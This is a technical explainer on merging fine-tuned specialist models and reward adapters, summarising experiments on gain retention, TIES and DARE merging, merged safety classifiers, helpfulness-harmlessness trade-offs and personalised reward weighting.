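The measure becomes unreliable when the specialist's own gain is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. Suppose a specialist raises accuracy from 70% to 72% on 200 test pairs, a gain of four pairs. A merged model that scores 71% has kept 50% of that gain. Two more correct pairs would raise the figure to 100%, and two fewer would lower it to 0%.

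The formula also doesn't measure anything outside the specialist's domain, such as DogeRM's small losses on safety pairs, so gain kept is useful only alongside a measure of general accuracy.

### The Altair-Nidhogg experiments

Three researchers at Intel applied this measure in *Altair-Nidhogg*, published in November 2026. They evaluated 156 models, all derived from one released checkpoint of Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Laya reads the question and all the options in one pass, and a scorer outputs one logit per option. The model chooses the option with the highest logit, much as best-of-N sampling chooses the answer with the highest reward.

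The resemblance to a reward adapter is limited because the researchers fine-tuned all of Laya's weights instead of training LoRA adapters, and because their labels mark the correct option rather than the answer people prefer. A language model wrote both the cases and the labels, although a second model agreed with at least 94% of the labels in each held-out set it checked.

The general model is Laya fine-tuned on 2,818 examples. Each specialist started from the same released checkpoint and trained on those examples plus several hundred that teach one skill.

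| Skill | Test items | General model | Specialist | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going by an option's description when its name is misleading | 951 | 32.7% | 82.3% | 49.6 |
| Sorting human-resources requests into 12 categories | 273 | 84.2% | 90.8% | 6.6 |
| Ignoring inserted instructions that name a wrong option | 106 | 86.8% | 95.3% | 8.5 |
| Finding the relevant text among long filler | 106 | 66.4% | 91.5% | 25.1 |

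A fifth specialist, trained without shuffling the order of the options, was supposed to make decisions that don't depend on that order. Its decisions were independent of order less often than the general model's (88.6% against 92.8%), so it had no gain for a merge to preserve, and the researchers left it out of their main results.

For each merge, the researchers subtracted the general model's weights from each specialist's, multiplied the four differences by λ, and added them to the general model. The next table gives the gain kept for each skill, with 95% intervals for the mean. The last column gives the change in general accuracy, which they measured on 743 items from six other test sets, where the general model scored 92.6%.

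| Model | Misleading names | Human resources | Inserted instructions | Filler | Mean gain kept | General accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, λ = 0.25 | 51% | 50% | 44% | 62% | 52% (38–64) | +1.7 |
| Scaled sum, λ = 0.5 | 82% | 78% | 56% | 86% | 75% (62–88) | +1.1 |
| Full sum, λ = 1 | 74% | 56% | −22% | 62% | 42% (3–63) | −9.0 |
| TIES, keeping 20% of entries | 65% | 61% | 56% | 76% | 64% (50–76) | +1.5 |
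| Joint training, first run | 101% | 139% | 122% | 118% | 120% (104–162) | +0.3 |
| Joint training, second run | 102% | 111% | 144% | 108% | 116% (104–149) | +0.9 |

Joint training was the only method that kept all four skills. Its retention could exceed 100% because training for one skill sometimes helped another. For example, the human-resources specialist also raised accuracy on texts with filler from 66.4% to 77.0%.

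The plain average of all four specialists kept about half of each gain while using a quarter of each specialist's weight change. Its losses seem to come from dilution rather than conflict between the specialists. Averages of two specialists kept 75% of the gains, averages of three kept 61% and the average of all four kept 52%. Adding a second specialist at half strength to one already at half strength raised accuracy on the first specialist's skill by 1.4 points on average.

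Doubling λ to 0.5 recovered much of the diluted skill with no measurable loss of general accuracy. The researchers chose this value using the test items, so the 75% figure is probably somewhat too high.

The full sum of the four specialists lowered general accuracy by 9.0 points, although separately, at full strength, they changed it by only −0.7, +0.9, +1.1 and +0.3 points. Testing each specialist alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a full sum is safe. In Aharon and colleagues' merge of four public adapters, however, the adapters' separate effects on mathematics accuracy added up to almost exactly the total loss.

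### Why most of a specialist's weight change is noise

Two training runs on the same data end at different weights because of chance factors such as the order of the examples. The Intel researchers estimated how much of a specialist's difference from the general model reflects its extra training and how much is this noise. If each difference is a fixed signal plus independent noise, the cosine similarity between the differences from two separate pairs of runs equals the signal's share of the squared length. The cosines were 0.04 and 0.02 for the two specialists with repeated runs, so the signal's estimated share is about 3%.

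This estimate is rough because a control comparing differences from unrelated specialists also gave a cosine of 0.02, and because one of the two specialists was the one that showed no gain. Even if the true share were several times larger, most of the weight change would still be noise.

The same model of signal and noise suggests why the full sum failed. Let the general model's weights be c + n₀, where c is what all runs have in common and n₀ is the noise of its own run. Specialist i is then c + sᵢ + nᵢ, where sᵢ is its skill. Adding λ times each of the four differences to the general model gives

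c + λ(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) + λ(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄) + (1 − 4λ)n₀

If the noise terms are independent and have equal variance, the merged model's noise variance is 4λ² + (1 − 4λ)² times that of a single run. This ratio is 0.25 for the average (λ = 0.25), 2 for λ = 0.5 and 13 for the full sum (λ = 1). The full sum is noisy partly because it subtracts the general model's noise four times, once for each specialist.

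This calculation is an inference from the researchers' noise model, not one of their results. It fits the sharp fall in general accuracy at λ = 1, but it doesn't fully explain the rise at λ = 0.25, because averaging four training runs of the general model should also cut the noise variance to a quarter, yet it raised general accuracy by only 0.3 points.

This problem should be smaller for reward adapters on a frozen base. Each adapter's update is the exact difference from the base, so the full sum of four would have a noise variance of 4 instead of 13. But each adapter may have learned the same general preference for good answers, and a full sum would add that shared change four times.

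### How far to trust a single gain-kept figure

Three of the four specialists had only one training run. The researchers rebuilt the merge using two other runs of the fourth specialist, for misleading names. The average then kept 55% and 46% of the gains, compared with 52% in the original merge. The full sum kept 57% and 66%, compared with 42% originally, and its loss of general accuracy ranged from 6.3 to 10.1 points.

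Some of this variation comes from the small size of the tests. The inserted-instructions specialist got only 9 more of the 106 items right than the general model did, so each item changes the share of that gain kept by 11 percentage points. Two wrong answers on this test account for nearly all of the fall in the average from 52% to 46%.

The mean also gives this nine-item gain the same weight as the gain of almost 50 points on misleading names. If we instead divide the total points gained across all four skills by the specialists' total, the average merge keeps 53% and the full sum keeps 60%, which reverses their order. The case against the full sum therefore rests on its loss of general accuracy, not on the mean share of the gains it keeps.

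The share of a specialist's gain that survives also depends on the baseline. On texts with filler, the released checkpoint scored 80.0%, and general fine-tuning lowered this to 66.4%, so part of the specialist's gain over the general model is recovered accuracy. The four-way average keeps 62% of the specialist's gain on this skill when measured from the general model, but only 17% when measured from the released checkpoint.

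### TIES, DARE and moving only part of the model

At its default settings, TIES kept more of the specialists' gains than the plain average and left general accuracy intact. With the best settings for each, TIES did about as well as a plain sum, keeping 76% of the gains against 75%, though the researchers chose both settings using the test items. The advantage of TIES in this experiment was that its defaults worked without a search.

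Most of the benefit came from electing signs. TIES without the trimming step kept 59%, while trimming followed by a plain average kept only 31%. Sign election also makes the merged change larger, because it divides by the number of specialists that agree at each weight instead of by all four. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this larger change from the benefit of removing conflicts.

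DARE did not repair the full sum. The sum still lost about 9.5 points of general accuracy, and it kept 44% of the gains when DARE dropped half of the entries at random and 38% when it dropped nine tenths. This is expected, because DARE preserves each vector on average. Leaving out DARE's rescaling step at the 90% drop rate restored general accuracy, but only because it shrank the change to about a tenth of its size, and the share of the gains kept fell to 22%.

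The researchers also copied parts of each specialist into the general model, leaving the other weights unchanged. Copying only the head, including the scorer, kept 0% of the gain for three skills and −1% for filler. Yet the head accounts for about half of the squared weight change, so most of the change there was probably noise. Copying the lower half of the encoder kept 78% of the gain on misleading names, 100% on human resources, 44% on inserted instructions and 98% on filler.

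For reward adapters, this supports freezing one shared scoring head, since most of the skills worked with the general model's head. But that head had already been trained for the same kind of decision, so a head that has never learned to score answers might not work as well.

### Weight averaging against prediction ensembles

The researchers also ran the four specialists separately and combined their predictions. The version closest to score ensembling took the geometric mean of the probabilities, which chooses the same option as averaging the logits. It kept 36% of the gains (21% to 49%), compared with 52% for averaging the weights. Averaging the probabilities directly kept 28%. Both ensembles did slightly better than weight averaging on general accuracy, raising it by 2.3 and 2.0 points.

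WARM's toy model implies the opposite order for specialists, because a skill that only one of four models has should lose more from weight averaging than from score averaging. In Laya, the skills responded strongly to small weight changes. Moving halfway from the general model to a single specialist kept 67% of the gain on average, whereas in the toy model a skill's influence grows with the square of its strength. The intervals for the two methods overlap, so this doesn't prove that weight averaging is better, but it weakens the case for treating a score ensemble as an upper limit on what a merge can keep.

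### Unfamiliar tests and retrained general models

Most of the test items came from the same generator as the training data. To check whether merging reduced accuracy on other kinds of data, the researchers added 800 questions from public benchmarks and 156 customer tickets that mixed languages, such as Hindi and English. They learned little from the benchmark questions, because both the released checkpoint and the general model scored only about 36%.

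On the mixed-language tickets, the general model scored 96.2%. The average scored 95.5%, TIES scored 93.6%, and the two jointly trained models scored 93.6% and 95.5%. These scores differ by at most four tickets. The full sum fell to 89.1%, and the worst DARE merge to 88.5%.

Another experiment tested whether specialists' weight differences carry over to a retrained general model. The researchers computed each specialist's difference from the original general model and added it to two other training runs of that model. On average, this produced 103% of the gain for filler, 79% for misleading names, 64% for human resources and 61% for inserted instructions. General accuracy fell by an average of 1.7 points. An old specialist can therefore be worth reusing after the general model is updated, but its accuracy needs testing again.

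All of these experiments use the same base model, and the specialists share roughly 80% of their training examples with the general model. The researchers describe this as the best case for merging. Adapters trained on unrelated domains could lose more when merged.

### Merged safety classifiers

Safety classifiers also closely resemble reward models, because they use a small output layer instead of generating text. In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers of about a gigabyte or less to label prompts as safe or unsafe under a given policy. Some classifiers specialise in one policy, while another was trained on a million synthetic examples covering many policies, with the policy's description included in the input.

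For each policy, the merge combined up to six of the best classifiers, including the multi-policy one. A search tried up to 50 combinations of merge weights and layers and kept the one with the highest F₁ score on a validation set. The table gives average F₁ scores for classifiers trained on synthetic data.

| Test | Single-policy | Multi-policy | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven public test sets, multilingual E5 encoder | 82.0 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
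| Six public test sets, RoBERTa encoder | 57.9 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Four policies labelled by experts | 87.3 | 88.5 | 89.5 |

The merged classifiers scored highest on average, but this doesn't show that merging can replace joint training, because the multi-policy classifier was one of the models available to the merge. That classifier accounts for most of the improvement over the single-policy classifiers, and merging added at most one point to its average. O'Neill and colleagues note that merging models trained on single tasks still performs worse than training on all the tasks together.

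On one public test set, BeaverTails, the single-policy classifier scored 77.8 and the multi-policy one 76.2. The merge also scored 76.2, so it recovered almost none of the single-policy classifier's advantage. Because the search ran separately for each policy, the results show that merging can slightly improve a classifier for one policy at a time, not that a single merged model keeps several specialists' skills. The search usually did best when it merged the internal layers and took the classification layer from the single best model, which is consistent with the head experiment on Laya.

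### Merging a specialist back into its base

Merging a single specialist with its base model can also protect general ability. Laskar, Fu and Shashi Bhushan TN (2026) tested this in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, using language models that write labels, summaries and answers for customer support. They fine-tuned a separate model for each of eight tasks, four from public datasets and four from a company's own call transcripts, and averaged each specialist with its base model in equal parts. The table gives the average change in score relative to the unmerged specialist, on its own task and on the other three tasks in its group.

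| Tasks | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public: own task | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Public: other tasks | +4.3 | +4.0 | +14.8 | +6.9 | +13.1 |
| Company: own task | −9.6 | −6.4 | −1.1 | −2.6 | +1.7 |
| Company: other tasks | +2.0 | +7.0 | +9.1 | +10.9 | +16.3 |

For models with at least 4 billion parameters, merging lowered performance on the specialist's own task by at most 2.6 points and recovered 7 to 16 points on the other tasks. The two smallest models lost more on the company's tasks and recovered less.

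An equal mixture isn't always the best choice. As with Laya, a small step towards one Qwen3.5-9B specialist captured most of its skill. The specialist classified call outcomes with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for its base. A mixture with 20% of the specialist reached 77.8%, or 81% of the gain, and one with 30% reached 82.2%, or 94% of the gain. At 20%, the model still scored 46.7 at listing action items and 53.8 at summarising meetings, whereas the unmerged specialist scored below 4 on both.

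The large recoveries probably overstate what a reward model would gain. A specialist trained to write short labels can fail completely at writing a summary, and Laskar and colleagues scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference. A reward model always outputs a number, so its judgement may deteriorate outside its domain but its output format does not. Interpolating an image reward model back towards its starting point also failed to restore its visual understanding without reducing its preference accuracy.

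Combining several specialists was less successful. Laskar and colleagues used TIES to merge the specialists for the public tasks, and the merged model did not match one trained jointly on all four tasks. Adding a fourth specialist to a merge of three did not improve the average score. On the public tasks, the jointly trained model averaged only 1.2 points below the separate specialists. This agrees with the Laya results, although the models and tasks are very different.

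### A test protocol for a merged reward model

Published tests of merging rarely measure everything that matters for a reward model. A fuller test would compare the merged model with the general reward model, each specialist and, if the data are available, a jointly trained model. It would use one set of pairs to choose λ and the merging method, and a separate set to report results.

**Accuracy in each domain.** Evaluation starts with pairwise accuracy in each specialist's domain, reported as a raw score and as gain kept. If the merged model and the specialist disagree on a share q of n pairs, the standard error of gain kept is at most about √(q/n) divided by the specialist's gain, treating that gain as exactly known. With disagreement on 10% of pairs and a gain of 10 points, 1,000 pairs give a standard error of 10 percentage points. A gain of 2 points would need 25,000 pairs for the same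 precision, so it is better to report only the raw accuracies when the gain is that small.

The answers in the test pairs should come from several language models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers written by the model they were built from, which can distort comparisons between reward models built from different models.

**General accuracy.** A broad benchmark such as RewardBench 2 covers skills that no specialist was meant to change. The developer should compare the scores for each category, because an improvement in mathematics can hide a loss in safety in the overall score.

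**Margins and calibration.** A merge can preserve a ranking while changing how confident the model is in it. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Halfway from Laya's released checkpoint to the general model, the merge had gained 85% of the total improvement in accuracy, but its calibration error was 16.8%, compared with 4.0% for the general model. For a reward model, the confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability. If the error is large because margins are generally too wide or too narrow, dividing all the scores by a constant fitted on held-out pairs can correct them.

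The Ties category of RewardBench 2 (unrelated to the TIES merging method) tests margins in another way. It uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. A merged model that kept its specialists' arbitrary preferences among correct answers could fail this test even if it never scored a wrong answer above a correct one.

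The specialists agree on most pairs, and those pairs can't show which specialist dominates the merged model. Suppose a medical and a coding specialist agree on 900 of 1,000 pairs and are right about all of them, and the medical specialist is right about 80 of the other 100. A merged model that always matches the coding specialist's choice would still score 92%. The developer should therefore collect the pairs on which the specialists disagree, have someone qualified in both fields label them, and report accuracy on them separately.

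Each specialist needs at least two or three training runs with different random seeds, and the merge should be rebuilt with each run. Repeated runs of the general model show how much accuracy varies when only the seed changes. If the difference between two merging methods is no larger than this variation, the experiment has not shown that either is better.

Best-of-N sampling is the less compute-intensive way to test a reward model in use. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from a fairly weak language model. Stronger models often answered correctly every time, so the reward model's choice made little difference.

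If the merged model is meant for reinforcement learning, the developer also has to test it by training a policy with it. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Some of the reward models had deliberately reversed training labels, and the worst, which scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, reduced the policy's average to 38.0. Reward models with decent scores, trained from the policy's model family on similar prompts, raised it to about 60. But the reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, came from a different starting model and raised the average only to 54.5. They conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning.

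Two reward models from the right family also produced weaker policies, which scored 57.0 and 58.5, when their preference data came from different prompts than the policy's training. This mismatch is a particular concern for merged specialists, because each was trained only on its own domain. The policy should therefore share the adapters' base model and train on general prompts as well as prompts from every specialist's domain. Domain experts or automatic checks, such as running the code, should then judge the policy's answers, because the merged reward model's errors can't be detected from its own scores.

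## Trade-offs between competing preferences

Reward models specialised for medicine and coding mostly score answers to different prompts, so a merged model could in principle keep both skills in full. Objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to combine because their reward models score the same answers and sometimes rank them in opposite orders. When two objectives conflict on a pair of answers, a model that gives each answer a single score can agree with only one of them. If their labels conflict on 30% of pairs, the model's accuracy averaged across the two objectives can be at most 85%. No merging method can exceed this limit, so the developer has to decide how often to favour each objective when they conflict.

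### Pareto fronts and weighted sums

An answer is on the Pareto front if no alternative improves on it in one objective without being worse in another. The same definition applies to models. The usual way to choose a point on the front is linear scalarisation, which gives each objective a weight and adds up the weighted scores:

R = w·r_helpful + (1 − w)·r_harmless

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and two reward models give three possible answers the invented scores below.

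| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | R at w = 0.2 | R at w = 0.5 | R at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chemical details | 9 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Warning with a list of products | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Refusal | 1 | 9 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

All three answers are on the Pareto front. The refusal scores highest when the weight w is below 0.25, the warning when w is between 0.25 and 0.71, and the full details when w is above 0.71.

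Now suppose the warning is badly written and scores only 4 on both objectives. It is still on the front, because the details are less harmless and the refusal is less helpful. But no value of w makes it the top-scoring answer. The details score above 4 whenever w is more than 0.29, and the refusal does whenever w is less than 0.62, so at least one of them always beats the warning. The warning lies below the straight line between the other two answers, in a concave part of the front. Maximising a weighted sum finds only the convex part, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues note in *Merge and Guide* (2025).

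A policy that gives the details half the time and refuses the other half would average 5 for helpfulness and 5.5 for harmlessness, better than the warning on both. However, each user receives only one answer and might prefer a mediocre warning to that gamble. Other rules can select the warning. If the developer requires a harmlessness score of at least 3, that rules out the details and leaves the warning as the most helpful answer. Maximising the lower of the two scores also selects the warning, since its lower score is 4, compared with 2 for the details and 1 for the refusal.

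### Combining scores, reward adapters or policies

A developer who wants a policy that balances two objectives can combine them at three different stages:

- **Score ensembling:** run both reward models, add their weighted scores and train one policy on the total.
- **Reward merging:** merge the two reward adapters and train one policy on the merged model's score.
- **Policy merging:** train one policy on each reward and merge the policies, as in rewarded soups, which uses the desired reward weights directly as merge coefficients.

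Offering users 11 balances between two rewards takes 11 reinforcement learning runs with either score ensembling or reward merging, but only two with policy merging. Compared with score ensembling, reward merging saves only the second reward model's forward pass. Its advantage is clearer in best-of-N sampling, where changing the balance requires no policy training.

As with WARM's reward models, merging the adapters gives nearly the same scores as ensembling their outputs when the adapters are close enough that the score is almost linear in the weights between them.

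Policy merging needs a further condition, because the best policy for a weighted reward is not generally the weighted average of the best policies for each reward. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that has two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best policies for the separate rewards are (1, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which has a mean reward of −3.5. Training on the mean reward instead gives (2, −0.6), with a mean reward of −2.6. The second reward is four times as steep along y, so the best compromise is closer to the second policy's y value. Unequal curvature is also why merging and joint training give different results.

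Xie and colleagues' remedy, Bone Soup, trains each policy on a mixture of the rewards. In the example, one policy gives 60% of the weight to r₁ and the other gives 60% to r₂. Averaging these two policies gives (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best compromise. If each policy gives its main reward a share β, a user who wants to give r₁ a weight of μ needs the merge coefficient

λ = (μ + β − 1)/(2β − 1)

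for the policy that favours r₁, and 1 − λ for the other. With β = 0.6, a preference of 0.5 gives λ = 0.5, but a preference of 0.8 gives coefficients of 2 and −1. The merge then extrapolates well beyond both trained policies. Xie and colleagues prove that, for two quadratic rewards that each have the same curvature in every direction, but different from each other's, Bone Soup beats rewarded soups for at least the middle 71% of preferences.

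Mixing the rewards also made reinforcement learning more stable in their experiments. A policy trained mostly on factuality, with other rewards mixed in, became more factual than one trained on factuality alone. A similar approach would train each reward adapter on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The adapters should then be closer together and their merge closer to linear, but this is untested.

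### The weight a merged reward adapter actually applies

Merging two reward adapters with weight λ does not necessarily produce a model that scores answers by the λ-weighted combination of their rewards. Suppose helpfulness depends on a change in one layer, while harmlessness depends on changes in two successive layers. Halving both adapters then halves the influence of helpfulness but cuts that of harmlessness to a quarter, so the merged model gives helpfulness two thirds of the weight instead of half. Differences in reward scale can shift the balance further.

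One way to measure the gap is to run both specialists and the merged model on the same held-out pairs and calculate each model's margin m between the two answers. A least-squares fit then estimates a and b in

m_merged ≈ a·m_helpful + b·m_harmless

The effective weight on helpfulness is a/(a + b). If the merge uses λ = 0.5 and the fit gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the effective weight is 0.75. Repeating the merge and fit at several values of λ produces a calibration curve, from which the developer can read the λ that gives the intended balance. The fit's residuals show how far the merged model departs from any weighted sum of the specialists. The test set needs many pairs on which the specialists disagree, because a fit can't separate a from b if the two specialists' margins always rise and fall together.

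Merged policies have the same problem. Shen and colleagues infer a person's reward weights and use them as merge coefficients. To prove that the resulting policy is the best available merge, they must separately assume that the person's true reward weights are also the best merge coefficients.

Direct tests of merged reward adapters on conflicting preferences are hard to find. In the closest experiment, Xie and colleagues merged value models, which score every possible next token of an unfinished answer by the predicted reward for the finished answer. They trained one value model per objective, interpolated between the models' weights and used the merged model to steer a language model's choice of tokens. For helpfulness against either harmlessness or humour, each reward stayed above the straight line between the two specialists' results. For two measures of summary quality, a few points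 fell slightly below it. They also found that combining the scores of separate value models gave relatively poor control over the balance between objectives.

This is encouraging evidence that scorers trained on conflicting objectives can be merged without a collapse. But the researchers measured the reward of the generated text, which also depends on the language model being steered. They didn't test whether the merged model ranked pairs of answers as a weighted sum would. When they steered a single fixed language model, the results stayed within a narrow range at every steering strength. A curve that bends above the straight line also means λ = 0.5 doesn't produce a halfway balance.

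### Merging image generators trained on different rewards

There is better evidence for merging policies. In *MapReduce LoRA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate adapter for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each of three rewards. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position, PickScore predicts which picture people prefer, and OCR measures whether written text is legible and correct. The researchers then averaged the adapters, added the result to the base model and started another round of training from the merged model. A single round is equivalent to rewarded soups.

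The table shows merges of the GenEval and PickScore adapters from two of these rounds. Before any training, the model scored 0.68 on GenEval and 21.78 on PickScore.

| Weight on the GenEval adapter | GenEval, round 1 | PickScore, round 1 | GenEval, round 3 | PickScore, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.82 | 23.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 23.08 | 0.84 | 23.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 22.55 | 0.91 | 22.77 |
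| 0.8 | 0.90 | 22.09 | 0.92 | 22.38 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 21.85 | 0.92 | 22.14 |

In round 1, both scores change almost linearly with the interpolation weight, so the weight is a good guide to the balance between them. The equal merge is about on the straight line for GenEval and slightly below it for PickScore. By round 3, the equal merge is above the line for both, so the compromise sacrifices less of each score.

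A single merge across all three rewards greatly weakened each skill. The next table shows, for each reward, the gain kept as a percentage of the specialist's gain.

| Model | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.601 |
| Specialist for that reward | 0.93 | 23.36 | 0.934 |
| One equal merge | 0.79 (44%) | 22.28 (31%) | 0.805 (61%) |
| Four rounds of merging | 0.90 (88%) | 22.55 (49%) | 0.923 (97%) |
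| Joint training | 0.91 (92%) | 22.07 (18%) | 0.942 (102%) |

The jointly trained model did slightly better than repeated merging on GenEval and OCR but gained little on PickScore. Varying the proportions of the three datasets hardly changed its position on the Pareto front.

This version of joint training scored each picture only with the reward for its own dataset. Another version, closer to a weighted sum, averaged PickScore with the other reward for the same picture. It barely improved Stable Diffusion, with scores of 0.67, 21.83 and 0.641. It worked much better on a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, reaching 0.88 on GenEval and 0.952 on OCR. Because the results are so unstable, the comparison is weak evidence that merging is better than optimising a weighted sum.

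Four rounds also involve more training than one, with 7,400 total steps for the GenEval adapters compared with 4,100 for the single merge. Chen and colleagues therefore ran another test with the total number of steps fixed. Ten rounds beat one by 11.8% on GenEval, 1.6% on PickScore and 10.7% on OCR, but beat four rounds by only about 1% or less. Merging more often therefore helps even without extra training, and most of the benefit comes in the first few rounds.

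Chen and colleagues argue that repeated merging converges to the best model for the average reward. In general, this is only approximately true, and only if the rounds are short. In the y direction of Xie and colleagues' example, the separate optima are 1 and −1, and the best compromise is −0.6. If each round moves the first policy 20% of the way from the merged model to its own optimum, and the second, whose reward is steeper, 50% of the way, the merges settle at about −0.43. Shorter rounds bring them closer to −0.6. If every round runs until training converges, both policies reach their own optima and every merge returns to 0.

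These image rewards also conflict very little. The GenEval adapter slightly improved both of the other scores, and the PickScore adapter raised GenEval from 0.68 to 0.76. The losses from merging therefore came mostly from diluting each adapter's effect, rather than from conflict between the adapters. Chen and colleagues' experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama-2 7B is a closer test of competing values, and repeated merging outperformed both rewarded soups and Bone Soup in it. They report improvements of 43% and 137% over the base model, but percentages mean little for rewards with an arbitrary zero point.

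### Adding and subtracting preferences

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, merged language models rather than reward models. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each objective, they trained one policy on the original pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Subtracting the second policy's weights from the first's gives a preference vector:

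φ_helpful = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful

The merged policy is the base model plus a multiple of φ_helpful and a multiple of φ_harmless. The subtraction that produces each of these preference vectors cancels whatever both policies learned regardless of the labels, such as answer format. If the two policies had moved equally far in opposite directions, the preference vector would be twice as long as an ordinary task vector. The coefficient of 1 that Liang and colleagues used in their main test would then correspond to a coefficient of 2 on an ordinary task vector.

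The table compares their method with rewarded soups, using scores from two preference models trained on separate ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Base model | Helpfulness, rewarded soups | Helpfulness, preference vectors | Harmlessness, rewarded soups | Harmlessness, preference vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 1.39 | 4.76 | 3.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.81 | 2.00 | 5.57 | 3.25 |
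| Mistral-7B | −1.81 | 1.34 | 2.90 | 2.47 |

Preference vectors made all three models more helpful but less harmless than rewarded soups did, and GPT-4o's ratings showed the same pattern, so neither method dominates the other. Each method was tested with only one mixture, so the results can't show whether preference vectors reach a better Pareto front or a different point on the same one. The training also differed, because the rewarded soups policies learned from reward models through reinforcement learning.

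### Inferring a person's weights from choices

Most people would find it easier to choose between two answers than to say how much weight they give to helpfulness. Shen and colleagues' method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, infers the weights from such choices. For each pair, it standardises the rewards, subtracts answer B's rewards from answer A's and divides by the largest difference, which leaves a list d of numbers between −1 and 1. It then models the choice as

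P(the person chooses A) = σ(w·d/τ)

where w holds the person's reward weights and τ sets how noisy the choices are. Suppose A is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 0.5 on harmlessness. If the person chooses A, the weight on helpfulness is probably above one third, because that is where the two differences balance. The method starts with a prior centred on equal weights, updates it with every choice and uses the mean of the result as the merge coefficients.

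After making 100 choices each, simulated users preferred the personalised merge to an equal merge of the same adapters in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. Even ten choices brought some improvement. The simulated users were language models, and the only human check involved one of the researchers.

Fine-tuning a separate policy for each user with DPO on the same 100 choices worked better than merging. The merge won only 37.9%, 7.9% and 36.1% of comparisons against those policies on the three tasks. Merging avoids a training run for each user, but the quality is considerably lower.

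A simpler estimate of the coefficients, maximum likelihood without a prior, also produced better merges. The Bayesian version won 28.4%, 44.7% and 43.4% of comparisons against it. One likely reason is that the prior pulls the coefficients towards equality, which keeps all the adapters diluted. With up to 100 choices, the Bayesian coefficients varied less between samples of choices, but people still did not prefer the resulting output.

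Developers can also apply the inferred weights to rewards during training instead of using them as merge coefficients. Shen and colleagues did this for two of the simulated users, and the resulting radiology policies outperformed those trained with equal weights or with the other user's weights. A developer could use the same inference to set the balance between reward adapters, after calibrating λ.

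### Learning a shared set of rewards

Instead of training specialists separately and merging them later, a developer can learn rewards for many people together. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write each person's reward as a weighted sum of B basis rewards that everyone shares:

r_person(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + … + w_B R_B(x, y)

Training fits the basis rewards and everyone's weights at the same time, so the basis rewards don't have to match named objectives such as helpfulness. For a new person, the developer keeps the basis fixed and fits only that person's B weights, which takes few comparisons.

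In Bose and colleagues' experiments, each basis reward was a linear scoring head on the frozen features of an existing reward model. Because the heads all use the same features, merging them doesn't cause the gap between λ and the effective weight that merging adapters can.

LoRe predicted the choices of 643 new people in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, with 71.0% accuracy from about four examples each. A single reward model for everyone reached 61.0%. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 examples from each of 20 new labellers, LoRe reached 66.2% and the single model 60.0%. LoRe was also more accurate than the single model on simulated users, by 7 points when their preferences were very diverse and 3 points when they were similar. But each simulated user's preferences were a weighted mixture of ten reward models, which is what LoRe assumes, so the results on real people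 are better evidence.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, apply a similar idea to reward adapters, which share the LoRA matrix B but have a separate A for each person. They tested it on the five Reddit labellers with the most comparisons, using 5,373 training pairs from each. Average accuracy was 74.65% with Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the best competing method, and 66.93% with GPT-J 6B, compared with 66.13%. Because the adapters share B, averaging two people's A matrices gives exactly the average of their weight updates.

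When people share the matrix B, everyone's comparisons help to learn it, so each person needs to supply fewer. However, Liu and colleagues' error bound includes a term that more data can't remove. This term depends on how much of people's ideal weight changes falls outside the r directions that B can represent. The bound for one person also grows with their distance from those directions, so the guarantee is weakest for people with unusual preferences.

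Unlike merging, both approaches need everyone's comparisons in one place.

### When a compromise satisfies nobody

Averaging conflicting values can produce a result that no group wants. Suppose half of a hospital's patients want exact doses and the other half want a referral to a pharmacist. The first group scores an exact dose 9 and a referral 1, and the second group does the reverse. Both give a vague range of doses a 6. With equal weights, the vague range wins with an average of 6, against 5 for each of the other answers, even if neither group finds it useful.

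Merged reward adapters can also fail in a less predictable way. If the two groups' margins between a dose and a referral are equal and opposite, they cancel in the average, and a small incidental difference, such as answer length, decides the ranking.

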